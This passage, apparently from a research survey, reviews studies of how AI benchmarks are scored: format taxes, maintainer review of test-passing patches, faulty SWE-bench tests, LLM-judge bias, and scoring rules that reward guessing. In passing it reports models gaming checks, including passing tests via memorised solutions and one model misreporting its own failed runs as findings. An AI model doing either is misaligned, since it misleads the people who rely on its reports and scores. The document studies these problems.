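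P′(t) = P(t) / Z

Z is the total probability the model assigned to the permitted tokens. If the output has to begin with a brace and the model assigned the brace a probability of 0.3, constrained decoding raises that probability to 1.

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) define the tax as a model's accuracy when it answers freely minus its accuracy when it has to use a format. They tested ten models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles, using JSON and three other formats. The formats included fields for both reasoning and the answer. To separate the effect of the prompt from that of constrained decoding, they ran the same prompt with and without constrained decoding.

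With hidden reasoning turned off, just asking for a format lowered the six open models' accuracy by an average of 3.9 points. Enforcing the format lowered it by another 1.6 points but raised the share of outputs in the right format from 55.7% to 92.2%. Lee and colleagues concluded that the prompt causes most of the loss and that better decoding methods can recover only a little of it.

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, reached the opposite conclusion from 200 grade-school problems, also with hidden reasoning turned off.

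| Model | Free answer | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

Asking for JSON raised the accuracy of two models and lowered the third's by 3.4 points. Enforcing JSON lowered the three models' accuracy by 1.2, 4.4 and 25.3 points, although the figure for gpt-oss-20b is noisier than the others.

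Qwen3-8B appears in both studies, so the choice of model cannot fully explain the conflict. Lee and colleagues found that requesting JSON lowered its accuracy on competition mathematics by 9.1 points on average, and that enforcing the format lowered it by about 6.5 more. On Verma's easier problems, requesting JSON raised accuracy and enforcing it barely changed the result. The studies also used different prompts.

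Results from SmolLM3-3B, one of Lee and colleagues' smaller models, suggest that the prompt matters a great deal. The model solved 67.4% of the competition problems when it answered freely. The table shows how many points it lost when it had to use JSON, for each way the prompt described the format.

| What the prompt contained | Loss from the request | Further loss from enforcement | Total loss |
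|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 4.0 | 20.2 | 24.2 |
| Format rules and examples | 16.6 | 5.3 | 21.9 |

The total loss is similar in both rows, but when the prompt describes the format more fully, more of it comes from the request and less from the decoder. With the rules in the prompt, the model's output may already tend to follow them, which leaves less for the decoder to change. This result comes from one model on one task and may not be typical, but it shows how two researchers could measure much the same loss and attribute it to different causes.

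It also shows that an average of 1.6 points can hide a loss of 20, so Verma's result for Llama 3.1 8B is less surprising than it seems next to Lee and colleagues' average. Both results support Verma's advice that developers test enforcement on the model they intend to use.

### How scoring changes the result

Some of the apparent accuracy loss comes from how researchers score answers. Verma applied three rules for finding the final answer to the same set of Qwen3-8B outputs, and measured accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 90.4%. Asking for JSON puts the answer in a known place, so a small gain like Qwen3-8B's 4.2 points could come from easier scoring. Format markup can also make scoring harder. Lee and colleagues' scoring program missed right answers surrounded by markup, and replacing the program with an LLM judge cut the average loss on mathematics from 10.1 points to 6.6.

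A length limit can be even more misleading. In Verma's first run, Qwen3-8B appeared to solve only 27.2% of the problems when it answered freely, although it normally solves about 92%. Verma had left its hidden reasoning on, and many responses reached the limit before giving an answer.

*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) argues that enforcement does no harm in a fair comparison, and that other studies changed the prompt or the expected format along with the decoder. In its supporting proof, P is the probability that the model, having finished reasoning, writes the correct answer in the required format. Constrained decoding changes this to P/Z*, where Z* is the product of the values of Z at each step of that answer. Since Z* can't exceed 1, the probability can't fall.

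The proof assumes that the format permits the correct answer, that the reasoning is already fixed, and that a right answer in the wrong format counts as wrong. Dropping the last assumption can reverse the result. Suppose a model gives a right answer in valid JSON 60% of the time, a wrong answer in valid JSON 20% of the time, and a right answer in plain English the other 20%. If the first token decides between JSON and English, constrained decoding raises the share of right answers in JSON to 0.6/0.8, or 75%. Accuracy then rises from 60% to 75% for a program that can read only JSON, but falls from 80% to 75% for a person who can read both. Lee and colleagues gave credit for right answers in any format, which is one reason they could find a loss that the proof rules out.

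Nguyen and colleagues also tested enforcing a format after the reasoning was complete. Models joined the last letters of several names, and a second model extracted the answer from their working. Constraining the second model raised accuracy by 2.8 to 5.8 points for all six solvers compared. The constraint also ruled out answers that couldn't be valid for the task, so the gain didn't come purely from the format. The result doesn't apply to reasoning written inside JSON, which Nguyen and colleagues found can be less accurate than free reasoning.

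Enforcing a format can also change where an answer stops. Janghoon Lee's *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) measured this effect separately in tests where small models chose one of ten tools or declined to use any. On requests where declining was right, the smallest model lost 20.0 points in Korean when it had to stop after one line, then gained 19.5 when that line was restricted to the ten names or "None". Comparing only free answers with fully constrained ones would have shown a loss of 0.5 points and missed both effects. Across three models and two languages, the combined effect on these requests was a clear loss in four of six cases, by as much as 29.5 points. On requests that needed a tool, the constraint helped every time.

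Tool choice differs from the usual format tax because the constraint limits which answers the model can give as well as how it writes them. But stopping early could also affect accuracy in mathematics. If enforcing the format cut Llama 3.1 8B's working short, the 25.3-point loss Verma reports would be partly due to lost reasoning. Comparing the lengths of its answers with and without enforcement would help show whether this happened.

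### Less room to reason

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, argues that formats do harm when a model has no spare capacity for them. In the main experiment, four closed models attempted 100 hard competition problems, once with a short request to think step by step and once with a long JSON template whose fields included known values, an approach and verified steps. Fan also wrote a prompt that requested nearly all the same content in ordinary prose. Comparing the JSON and prose results separates the effect of the format from the effect of a longer, more demanding request.

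| Model | Step by step | Detailed prose | Long JSON template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 lost accuracy mostly because almost half its JSON responses reached the limit of 2,048 tokens. When Fan raised the limit to 8,192, accuracy recovered to 84.0%, 4.7 points below the step-by-step result. GPT-4o mini's loss is better evidence that formatting can interfere with reasoning, because its responses never reached the limit and raising it hardly helped.

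Accuracy also fell as the template grew. With a single field for reasoning, GPT-4o mini scored 58.3%, close to its score without JSON. With a medium template it scored 47.1%, and with the long one 36.3%. A template can also lower accuracy by leaving no room for reasoning. Fan found that GPT-4o scored 17.0% when the JSON contained only an answer and 58.7% when it also had a field for reasoning.

The most severe case was forced function calling, in which a model must reply by filling in the inputs to a piece of software. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 60% to 10%. In practice it wrote only the inputs, with no reasoning before them, and its median response shrank from 752 tokens to 328. When Fan let the model choose whether to call the function, it did so on only 8 of the 100 problems and scored 57%. The drop to 10% is better evidence of the harm from being unable to write out the working than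 of any harm from braces and quotation marks.

Spare capacity is harder to measure than template length. Sonnet and Haiku solved almost the same share of problems without JSON, so accuracy alone can't explain why only Haiku did worse with it. Fan points out that on the problems both solved, Sonnet used a median of 94 tokens and Haiku 665. Haiku therefore had less room left for a long template, which fits the results with a higher token limit. But a model can write at length without being near the limit of its ability, so the token counts are only indirect evidence about capacity in the broader sense.

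Lee and colleagues' results also include a counterexample to Fan's expectation that losses are largest when a model solves less than about 70% of the problems without a format. GPT-5.4 nano solved 65.4% of the logic puzzles when it answered freely, and gained between 7.4 and 13.5 points when asked for a format. They checked a sample of the improved answers and found that most of the earlier failures were genuine reasoning errors. The template seems to have made the model work through the clues more reliably. A format whose fields suit the task can therefore improve accuracy even when a model is below Fan's threshold.

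### What each study can show

The studies differ enough that several of their explanations can be right.

| Study | Models | Tasks | Where the model reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Six open, four closed | Competition mathematics, science, logic, writing | Inside the format, and before it in separate tests |
| Verma | Three open | Grade-school mathematics | Hidden reasoning off |
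| Nguyen and colleagues | Eleven open | Grade-school and competition mathematics, letter puzzles | Inside the format or before it |
| Fan | Five closed | Mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge | Inside the format, and before it in separate tests |

Lee and colleagues have the broadest evidence on how much accuracy is lost when a format is requested, although their open models have at most 32 billion parameters. Verma's experiment is much narrower, but it shows that enforcing a format can seriously reduce a particular model's accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues show that enforcement need not reduce accuracy if it begins after the model has finished reasoning. Fan did not test constrained decoding, so Fan's results can't show whether the loss comes from the request or the decoder. They do show that a template's length and a limit on output can matter as much as either.

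A fair test of the remaining disagreement would use the same models and problems throughout, vary how fully the prompt describes the format, and run each prompt with and without enforcing that format. It would record the length of the working each time and report accuracy twice, once counting all correct answers and once counting only correct answers in the required format.

### Do the newest models pay?

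Most of the newer closed models in these studies lose little or no accuracy when asked for a format. In Lee and colleagues' tests, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano gained an average of 1.2 to 2.5 points, while the older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2. Outsiders cannot tell whether the newer models improved through training on formats or through greater general ability, because the companies do not publish how they train them.

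Fan's results for Haiku agree with Lee and colleagues' under similar conditions. Haiku scored 90.3% with a light JSON template and 86.0% without JSON. Its accuracy fell sharply only with a long template and a low limit on length.

A model that stays accurate in one format may lose accuracy in another. GPT-5.4 nano handled enforced JSON well, but enforcing XML, a format that labels each part of a text with tags, cut its accuracy on competition mathematics by 59.4 points. It often gave a placeholder in place of the answer, such as a statement that it would proceed to solve the problem. GPT-5 nano did not have a drop this severe, so the newer model's training probably concentrated on JSON.

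Fan suspects that strong models seem unaffected by format requirements because researchers test them on problems that are too easy. On 133 AIME problems, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 96.2% without JSON and 91.0% with it, a difference of seven problems that could be chance. With extended thinking turned on for the JSON version, the gap shrank to three problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 originally scored 93% with the long template, but it scored 60% and 63% when Fan later repeated the test, while its other results stayed the same. Fan attributes the fall to a change in how Anthropic served the model. If that is wrong, the template can sometimes lower even a strong model's accuracy by about 30 points.

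### Reason first, format second

The studies agree that a model does better when it can finish reasoning before it has to produce the final format. There are several ways to arrange this:

- The developer can make two calls, so the model answers freely and then rewrites its answer in the format.
- One prompt can ask for free reasoning followed by JSON.
- A special token can switch on constrained decoding partway through a response.
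- A model with hidden reasoning can think before it starts the formatted response.

Answering freely and then reformatting in a second call significantly improved accuracy over a single formatted response in 42 of Lee and colleagues' 72 comparisons and worsened it in 2. Turning on hidden reasoning improved accuracy in 43 and worsened it in 11. Fan's single prompt recovered about 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o mini's. Qwen3-8B scored 7 points higher on the science questions after reformatting than when it answered freely, so the second call probably corrected or completed some answers as well as formatting them. Two calls take longer than one and use roughly twice as many tokens.

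Answering first and formatting afterwards works because a final answer is easy to copy. Once a model has worked out that the board holds 8,096 rooks, it can put the number into JSON without doing any more mathematics. Longer writing is harder to convert without losing something. When Lee and colleagues asked for essays and other prose in LaTeX, Qwen3-32B's quality score fell by 6.8 points without hidden reasoning and by 8.4 with it. Removing the LaTeX before judging did not restore the score, so the writing itself had got worse. Writing freely and then converting the text reduced the loss to 0.5 points without hidden reasoning and 2.6 with it.

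This may also explain why asking for shorter proofs in ProofRank made them less often correct, even though every model could reason before writing. Hidden reasoning helps keep the final answer correct, but ProofRank grades the proof, and the model still has to decide which steps to leave out. Writing a full proof and then shortening it would be closer to the two-call method, and similar to how the translator model in an earlier section rewrote finished solutions to make them easier to check.

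ProofRank's conciseness measure includes a step that shortens finished proofs, and about 94% of the shortened proofs kept the full argument. If that rate held, a model that proves half the problems would lose about 3 points by shortening its proofs afterwards, compared with the median loss of 10.9 from the strong request for conciseness. The shortened proofs would have to pass the same completeness check before anyone could conclude that this method loses less accuracy.

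## Does passing the tests mean the work is good enough to use?

Code that passes its tests is often not good enough to use. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked software maintainers to review AI-written code that had passed its tests, and they rejected more than half of it. Some of the rejected code was merely untidy, but some had bugs the tests had missed. The maintainers also rejected about a third of the human-written code they reviewed. Tests also reject some code that works.

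Benchmarks can check code with tests, much as they check mathematics against a known final answer. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming tasks, a model receives a bug report or feature request from one of 12 open-source Python projects and has to write a patch (a change to the project's code) without seeing the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, while others check that the patch has not broken anything else. A patch that passes all of them counts as correct, however it is written.

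### Would a maintainer accept it?

In the real projects, a patch also has to satisfy a maintainer, who decides whether to merge it into the shared code. For a study published in March 2026, METR recruited four maintainers, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn and one each from the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 of the benchmark's tasks, and either accepted each patch or requested changes. Nearly all the patches had passed the tests.

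The reviewers did not know whether a person or a model had written a patch. METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and the reviewers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a 34% acceptance rate became an adjusted score of 50%. METR counted patches that failed the tests as rejected.

The adjusted scores were on average 24.2 percentage points below the test scores, and the unadjusted scores were 34.9 points below. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of the tasks and that maintainers would have merged their work on about 23%, or 33% after adjustment.

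The reviewers' dislike of small imperfections explains at most part of the gap. They judged the average human patch 90% of the way to mergeable, which suggests that they rejected many patches over minor flaws. METR therefore tried a softer standard that accepted any patch more than 80% of the way there. About 85% of the human patches met this standard, but the models' adjusted scores were still only about half their test scores.

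The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. METR's margins of error leave out the uncertainty in the 68% figure, which comes from only 47 patches. The true rate could plausibly be between about 55% and 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 30 points. The gap also varied by project, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest, where one person did all the reviewing.

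### Poor style or missed bugs?

METR also recorded the main reason for all but a few of the rejections. Some patches did not properly fix the problem, some broke other code, and some worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

A patch that leaves the bug in place is incorrect, and a better test could catch it. Only the rejections for code quality show that correct code can still be unfit to use. Messy code may be more common than these rejections suggest, since a patch that was both buggy and messy was probably counted as buggy.

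The reasons patches fell short varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but reviewers also found more patches that passed without solving the problem. Maintainers found Claude Opus 4's patches hardly more acceptable than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, although many of its failures now involved only code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on code quality.

GPT-5 passed the tests about as often as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but METR found its code quality substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models. METR also estimated the task length, measured by how long a person would take, at which a model has a 50% chance of success. It made one estimate using test results to determine success and another using the maintainers' judgments.

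| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Task length, judged by tests | Task length, judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 min | 8 min |

GPT-5 ranks second by test results but ties for last by maintainers' judgments. METR warns that these estimates are unstable because the benchmark's tasks vary little in length, so the difference between two and four minutes means little by itself, though it is consistent with the reviewers' stated reasons. Like the equally accurate pair in ProofRank, these models have similar correctness scores but differ in how they write.

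### What METR's result leaves open

The models had one attempt at each task and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after a maintainer comments on it. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable code, and thinks better prompts could fix many of the problems. Nobody has tested that on these patches. Someone could add each project's conventions to the prompt, then count how many more patches the maintainers accept and how many fewer pass the tests. This would measure how much correctness is lost by asking for good style, as ProofRank did for proofs.

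Some of the conditions favoured the models. METR removed stray debugging files from the models' patches and told reviewers not to object to patches without new tests. The issues were old and the reviewers could not run the project's automatic checks, which made the review less realistic. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the study can't show how often maintainers would reject the work of current models.

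It also provides only weak evidence that the gap is growing. Adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, and for scikit-learn alone, adjusted acceptance rose faster than the test scores.

### Checking the structure with a program

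Reviewers' time is expensive, so Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (*Needle in the Repo*, 2026) wrote programs that check one aspect of how code is organised. They built 21 small C++ projects, each with a task that a model can complete either by a shortcut or in a way that keeps the code easy to change. Hidden tests check what the code does, and a hidden structural check tests whether the model took the shortcut.

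One task starts with a function that adds two numbers. In three steps, the model has to make it work for whole numbers, then for two kinds of decimal number, then for very large whole numbers. Seventeen of the 23 model configurations tested wrote a separate copy of the function for each type of number. The alternative is a template, a single definition that works for any type. Both versions pass every test, but the copies fail the structural check because each new type will need another copy.

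The 23 configurations produced 483 results across all 21 tasks. About 175 of these (36.2%) passed both the tests and the structural check, and another 64 passed only the tests. So more than a quarter of the results that passed the tests had the structural fault their task was designed to expose.

The addition task alone seems to account for 17 of those 64 results, and it is open to dispute because four one-line copies of a function are easy to read, and a developer who expects no further types might reasonably prefer them. Another task is more serious. The project already has code to interpret and validate search filters, and the model has to add support for filters in a new form. If it writes a second validator, someone has to keep the two sets of rules in agreement.

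Zhu and colleagues did not tell the models which quality they were checking, so the results describe how models write by default. The models' low overall scores shouldn't be taken as a measure of poor structure, because about half of the 483 results failed the ordinary tests. Any such failures also lower the 4.3% pass rate on tasks about limiting dependencies between parts of a program.

### Building on code that an agent wrote

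*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether code is easy to change, by having someone change it. Its method, CodeThread, turns an existing benchmark task into two steps. First, the researchers delete the contents of the relevant functions and ask an agent, a model that can edit files and run programs, to write them again. They keep the agent's version only if it passes the tests of existing behaviour and doesn't already solve the original task. The same agent then attempts the original task twice, starting once from the human code and once from its own.

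They ran four models on four benchmarks. In 12 of the 16 comparisons, the agent solved fewer tasks when it started from agent code. It solved more in three and the same number in one. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with longer changes.

Several of these differences are tiny. On one benchmark, the gap for every model was 3.1 points, or one task out of 32. On another, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 6.2 points higher with agent code, or one task out of 16. The combined data are more convincing. The agent succeeded from one starting point and failed from the other in 454 cases, and in 292 of those (64.3%) it succeeded from the human code.

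Patel and colleagues looked for properties that predicted which version would win. The length and complexity of the rewritten code, which software engineers often use to measure maintainability, did not predict the winner. The clearest predictor in the code was a change to how it checks inputs or handles errors. For instance, the agent's version might continue with an empty value when a value was missing, where the human code would stop with an error. When an LLM judge found such a change, the odds that human code would win were 1.83 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 2.92).

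Such a change is arguably a difference in correctness that the tests missed. The two versions behave alike only on the tested inputs, and the next change to the program may depend on how it handles other inputs. These changes also explain only part of the effect. The judge traced 20.6% of the failures on agent code to them, and the causes of most of the other failures are unknown.

The experiment shows how well agents build on agent code. People might find the same code easier or harder to extend, but testing this would have required recruiting many developers.

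### Does agent code last?

Other researchers measure how long code stays unchanged after real projects merge it. Their conclusions conflict, and Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) show in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* that the way researchers measure survival can determine what they conclude. They followed 854,139 lines of code in 215 projects and repeated the analysis 88 times, varying choices such as how to track a line that moves and whether to compare agents with people in the same project.

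The usual statistic is the hazard ratio, which is the rate at which still-untouched agent lines get changed divided by the same rate for human lines. A ratio above 1 means agent lines change sooner. For Devin, an agent that works with little supervision, 15 of the 22 analyses across projects showed its lines being modified sooner when every line counted as independent evidence. But one edit can rewrite hundreds of lines. When Rahman and colleagues allowed for the dependence between lines in the same project, only 3 of the 22 still showed a difference, no more than they got after shuffling the labels at random. Within projects, no analysis showed a difference.

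Results were steadier for agents that a developer supervises, mostly GitHub Copilot. Their code tended to last longer than human code, and the choices mainly changed the size of the difference. That doesn't show that the code was better, since a line can survive because nobody uses it, and developers also modify good code to add features.

The same caution applies to differences between agents. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) found signs that 6.1% of merged changes by OpenAI's Codex were undone within 90 days, compared with 14.5% of Devin's and 11.5% of people's. But Kraishan looked for these signs in the messages attached to later edits of each change's most heavily edited file, so an edit that undid something else in that file could count. Users also choose which agent gets which task, so the rates may partly reflect differences in the tasks. Rahman and colleagues re-ran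 the designs of five published studies, including Kraishan's, on their own data, and in each one a single methodological choice changed the result.

METR's study is less exposed to this problem because the maintainers judged the patches directly. However, METR calculated its margins of error as if the patches were independent, even though each reviewer's taste affects every patch they judge. With only four reviewers, the true margins are probably wider.

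### Tests that reject good code

A test can also be stricter than the task. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. At least 16% of the whole benchmark is therefore flawed.

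In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task involves making a diagram tool read Python's type hints, which state what kind of value a variable holds. The tests import a function called get_annotation, a name the task never mentions, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the task hadn't asked for. One task describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests also check the fixes for two other faults.

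A model can pass such tests if it remembers the original solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In its reasoning trace for one of them, the model recalled from a project's release notes that a particular option was added in a later version, and the hidden tests required that option. Memory may also explain part of human code's advantage in CodeThread, because a remembered fix would fit the original code better than an agent's rewrite.

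METR found far fewer wrongful rejections. Its reviewers looked at patches that had failed the tests on 27 tasks and would have accepted a failed patch on only one task. The two findings could both be right. OpenAI audited tasks that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests are most likely, and asked whether the tests could reject a working solution. METR asked whether a particular failed patch was good enough to merge, and a patch can fail an unfair test and still be bad. A sample of 27 tasks is also too small to rule out a rate of one in six.

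OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing that too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some have tests that are too strict, and others have tests so weak that an incomplete fix can pass. Human reviewers named weak tests as the most common fault in 9.4% of the tasks, compared with 4.1% for an automated review. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes a separate audit's estimate that 15% to 24% of tasks are unsolvable.

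Models can pass some broken tasks. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro reached 80.3%, but only about 70% of its tasks are sound, so the top-scoring model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, whether through weak tests, lucky guesses or memory. Strict tests can make a benchmark score too low and weak tests can make it too high, and the two errors need not cancel out for any particular model.

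### How good is the work when there are no tests?

Much professional work has no tests to pass. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gave models tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and its staff graded the results by hand. Each score is the share of a rubric's requirements that the output meets, judged by the standard for a human employee (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

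The October round covered six models and 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each. Hong and colleagues count that as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces of work if a person had submitted it. They also warn that the missing 35% may be the hardest part.

The failures again include both errors and poor presentation. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Claude Fable 5.1 drew a chart in Epoch's style that was too crowded to read easily, a fault that checking the plotted numbers would not reveal.

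Those two models were also close on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee reports overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. These similar scores don't show that the models had opposite strengths. GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

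Newer models still fall short of the employee standard. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on Epoch's tasks. None met the standard, not even the two that scored highest on the index.

Topping the benchmarks therefore doesn't mean that Epoch could use a model's work without correcting it. The result is weaker evidence about other employers, because a handful of tasks from one organisation may not resemble theirs. Epoch also drops tasks once models can do them, as it did with basic charts, so the remaining tasks make models look less useful than they are. The rubrics cover both mistakes and presentation, so an overall score doesn't show how much of the shortfall a good enough test would have caught.

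## How should a benchmark score more than right answers?

A benchmark should usually score correctness separately and report other qualities beside it. Correctness is easy to mark and hard to inflate, whereas the models that judge writing have biases that a developer could exploit, deliberately or not. But right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing, gives a nearly complete proof the same zero as a nonsensical one, and doesn't show whether a model would succeed again if the user reworded the question. Researchers have designed scores that address each of these problems, and which are worth using depends on who will read them.

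### The case for marking only correctness

A program can check thousands of answers against a key in seconds, and it will give the same answer the same mark next year. It applies the same rule to every company's model, and no model can raise its score by sounding confident or writing at length.

Answer keys contain mistakes. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test covering many academic subjects, had reference answers that were wrong or physically impossible. But once someone finds such a mistake, the benchmark's owners can correct the key and re-mark every model. An LLM judge's mistakes are harder to correct because they vary with the subject and the writing.

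In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) measured the mistakes LLM judges make when marking university mathematics proofs. Five models wrote more than 1,300 proofs for 272 problems from advanced undergraduate and early graduate courses. 48 experts marked the proofs, and then seven LLM judges marked them too. The experts passed 67.7%. One judge, Llama 4 Maverick, passed 90.2%, including about three quarters of the proofs the experts had failed. Even GPT-5.2 Pro, which matched the experts best overall, passed 38% of the proofs they had failed.

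DeepSeek-V3's pass rate of 72.2% was the closest to the experts' 67.7%, but only because its errors partly cancelled out. Out of 1,000 proofs, it would reject about 83 that the experts would pass and accept about 128 that they would fail. It was also too generous in some subjects and too harsh in complex analysis, so no single correction would fix its marks. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max tended to mark proofs dense with LaTeX notation slightly more generously, but the correlations were only about 0.16 and 0.17, so notation explains little of their leniency.

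All seven judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be stricter. But they graded only validity, where errors are easier to catch than in judgments of clarity.

Length is the best-known way to influence a judge, but its effect is less predictable than people often assume. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models that developers use to train chat models. For each grade-school maths problem, they prepared a wrong answer, a right answer of similar length, and a padded version of the right answer that was almost three times as long. Padding would not change how often an unbiased reward model preferred the right answer to the wrong one, but it did for all five.

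An older reward model chose the right answer more often when it was padded. Several newer ones chose it less often, apparently because their developers overcorrected for a preference for length when curating the training data. Autorubric, a grading tool by Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), offers length penalties as a remedy for verbosity bias, but these would worsen the bias of a judge that already penalizes length. Fein and colleagues instead found the direction in each reward model's internal activations that separated long answers from short ones, and removed it. This narrowed the gap between padded and unpadded answers in both kinds of model without making them worse at recognizing concise right answers.

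Cost is now a weaker objection to judged scores. RAND, a research organisation, reports that its best automatic grader matched a small pilot group of non-experts while using several orders of magnitude less time and money. But its graders' average errors ranged from 9 to 25 percentage points. Errors that large could hide most differences between leading models unless they affect every model equally.

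### Why right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

Suppose a model's best answer to a question has a 30% chance of being right. If a benchmark gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, that answer earns 0.3 points on average, while saying "I don't know" earns nothing. Guessing would still score higher on average if the chance were 1%.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved that abstaining is never the best response under right-or-wrong marking, whatever probability the model gives each answer. Some plausible answer must have a chance above zero of being right, so its expected score is above zero, while abstaining scores zero. They argue that this helps explain why models still state falsehoods with confidence, since developers choose between versions of a model largely by such scores. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined,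 nine used right-or-wrong marking and gave no credit for abstaining.

The usual remedy is to deduct points for errors. If an answer has probability p of being right and a wrong answer costs L points, then:

Expected score for answering = p − L(1 − p)

Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and abstaining scores 0. A model with a 30% chance of being right would average 0.3 − 3 × 0.7 = −1.8 points by answering, so it should abstain. With a penalty of L points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is greater than L/(1 + L), which is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for 3, and 90% for 9. A benchmark can create the same incentives without negative marks by giving partial credit for abstaining. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, giving 0.75 for "I don't know" has the same effect as the 3-point penalty.

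Several national exams have deducted marks for wrong answers and told candidates the rule in advance. Kalai and colleagues propose doing the same for models by stating the penalty in the question, an approach they call an open rubric. A later version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), tests the idea on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

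The researchers first tried a simple method for reducing errors without mentioning any penalty. The model answered each question twice, then compared its answers and abstained if they disagreed. The table shows results without and with this check. The wrong answers can be calculated from the other two columns.

| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 43 → 52 |
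| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 5 → 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 2 → 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 7 → 14 |

The check removed far more wrong answers than right ones from every model, yet it lowered every model's accuracy. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check, but would adopt it using the score in the last column, which subtracts 1 point for each error.

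Accuracy also depends on both what a model knows and how willing it is to guess. When the question included an instruction to make a best guess if unsure, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46%, while GPT-5's rose only from 49% to 50%. Much of the original gap between them came from questions Claude had declined to answer.

Stating the penalty in the question also helped, raising GPT-5's score under a 1-point penalty from 5 to 18, and to 30 when the model also checked its answers. But the models were still overconfident. With penalties of 3 or 9 points and no check, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better to say "I don't know" every time.

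Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state how sure a model should be before answering, so an open rubric tests a situation that is rare in ordinary use. The experiment shows only that the scoring rule changes which version of a model looks better. It does not test whether companies would train their models differently if leaderboards changed their rules.

### Can training teach a model when to decline?

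Rewarding a model for abstaining can change its behaviour considerably. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B with a reward of 1 if nothing in its response contradicted documents retrieved from the web, and 0 otherwise. A response of "I don't know" therefore earned the full reward, because it contradicted nothing.

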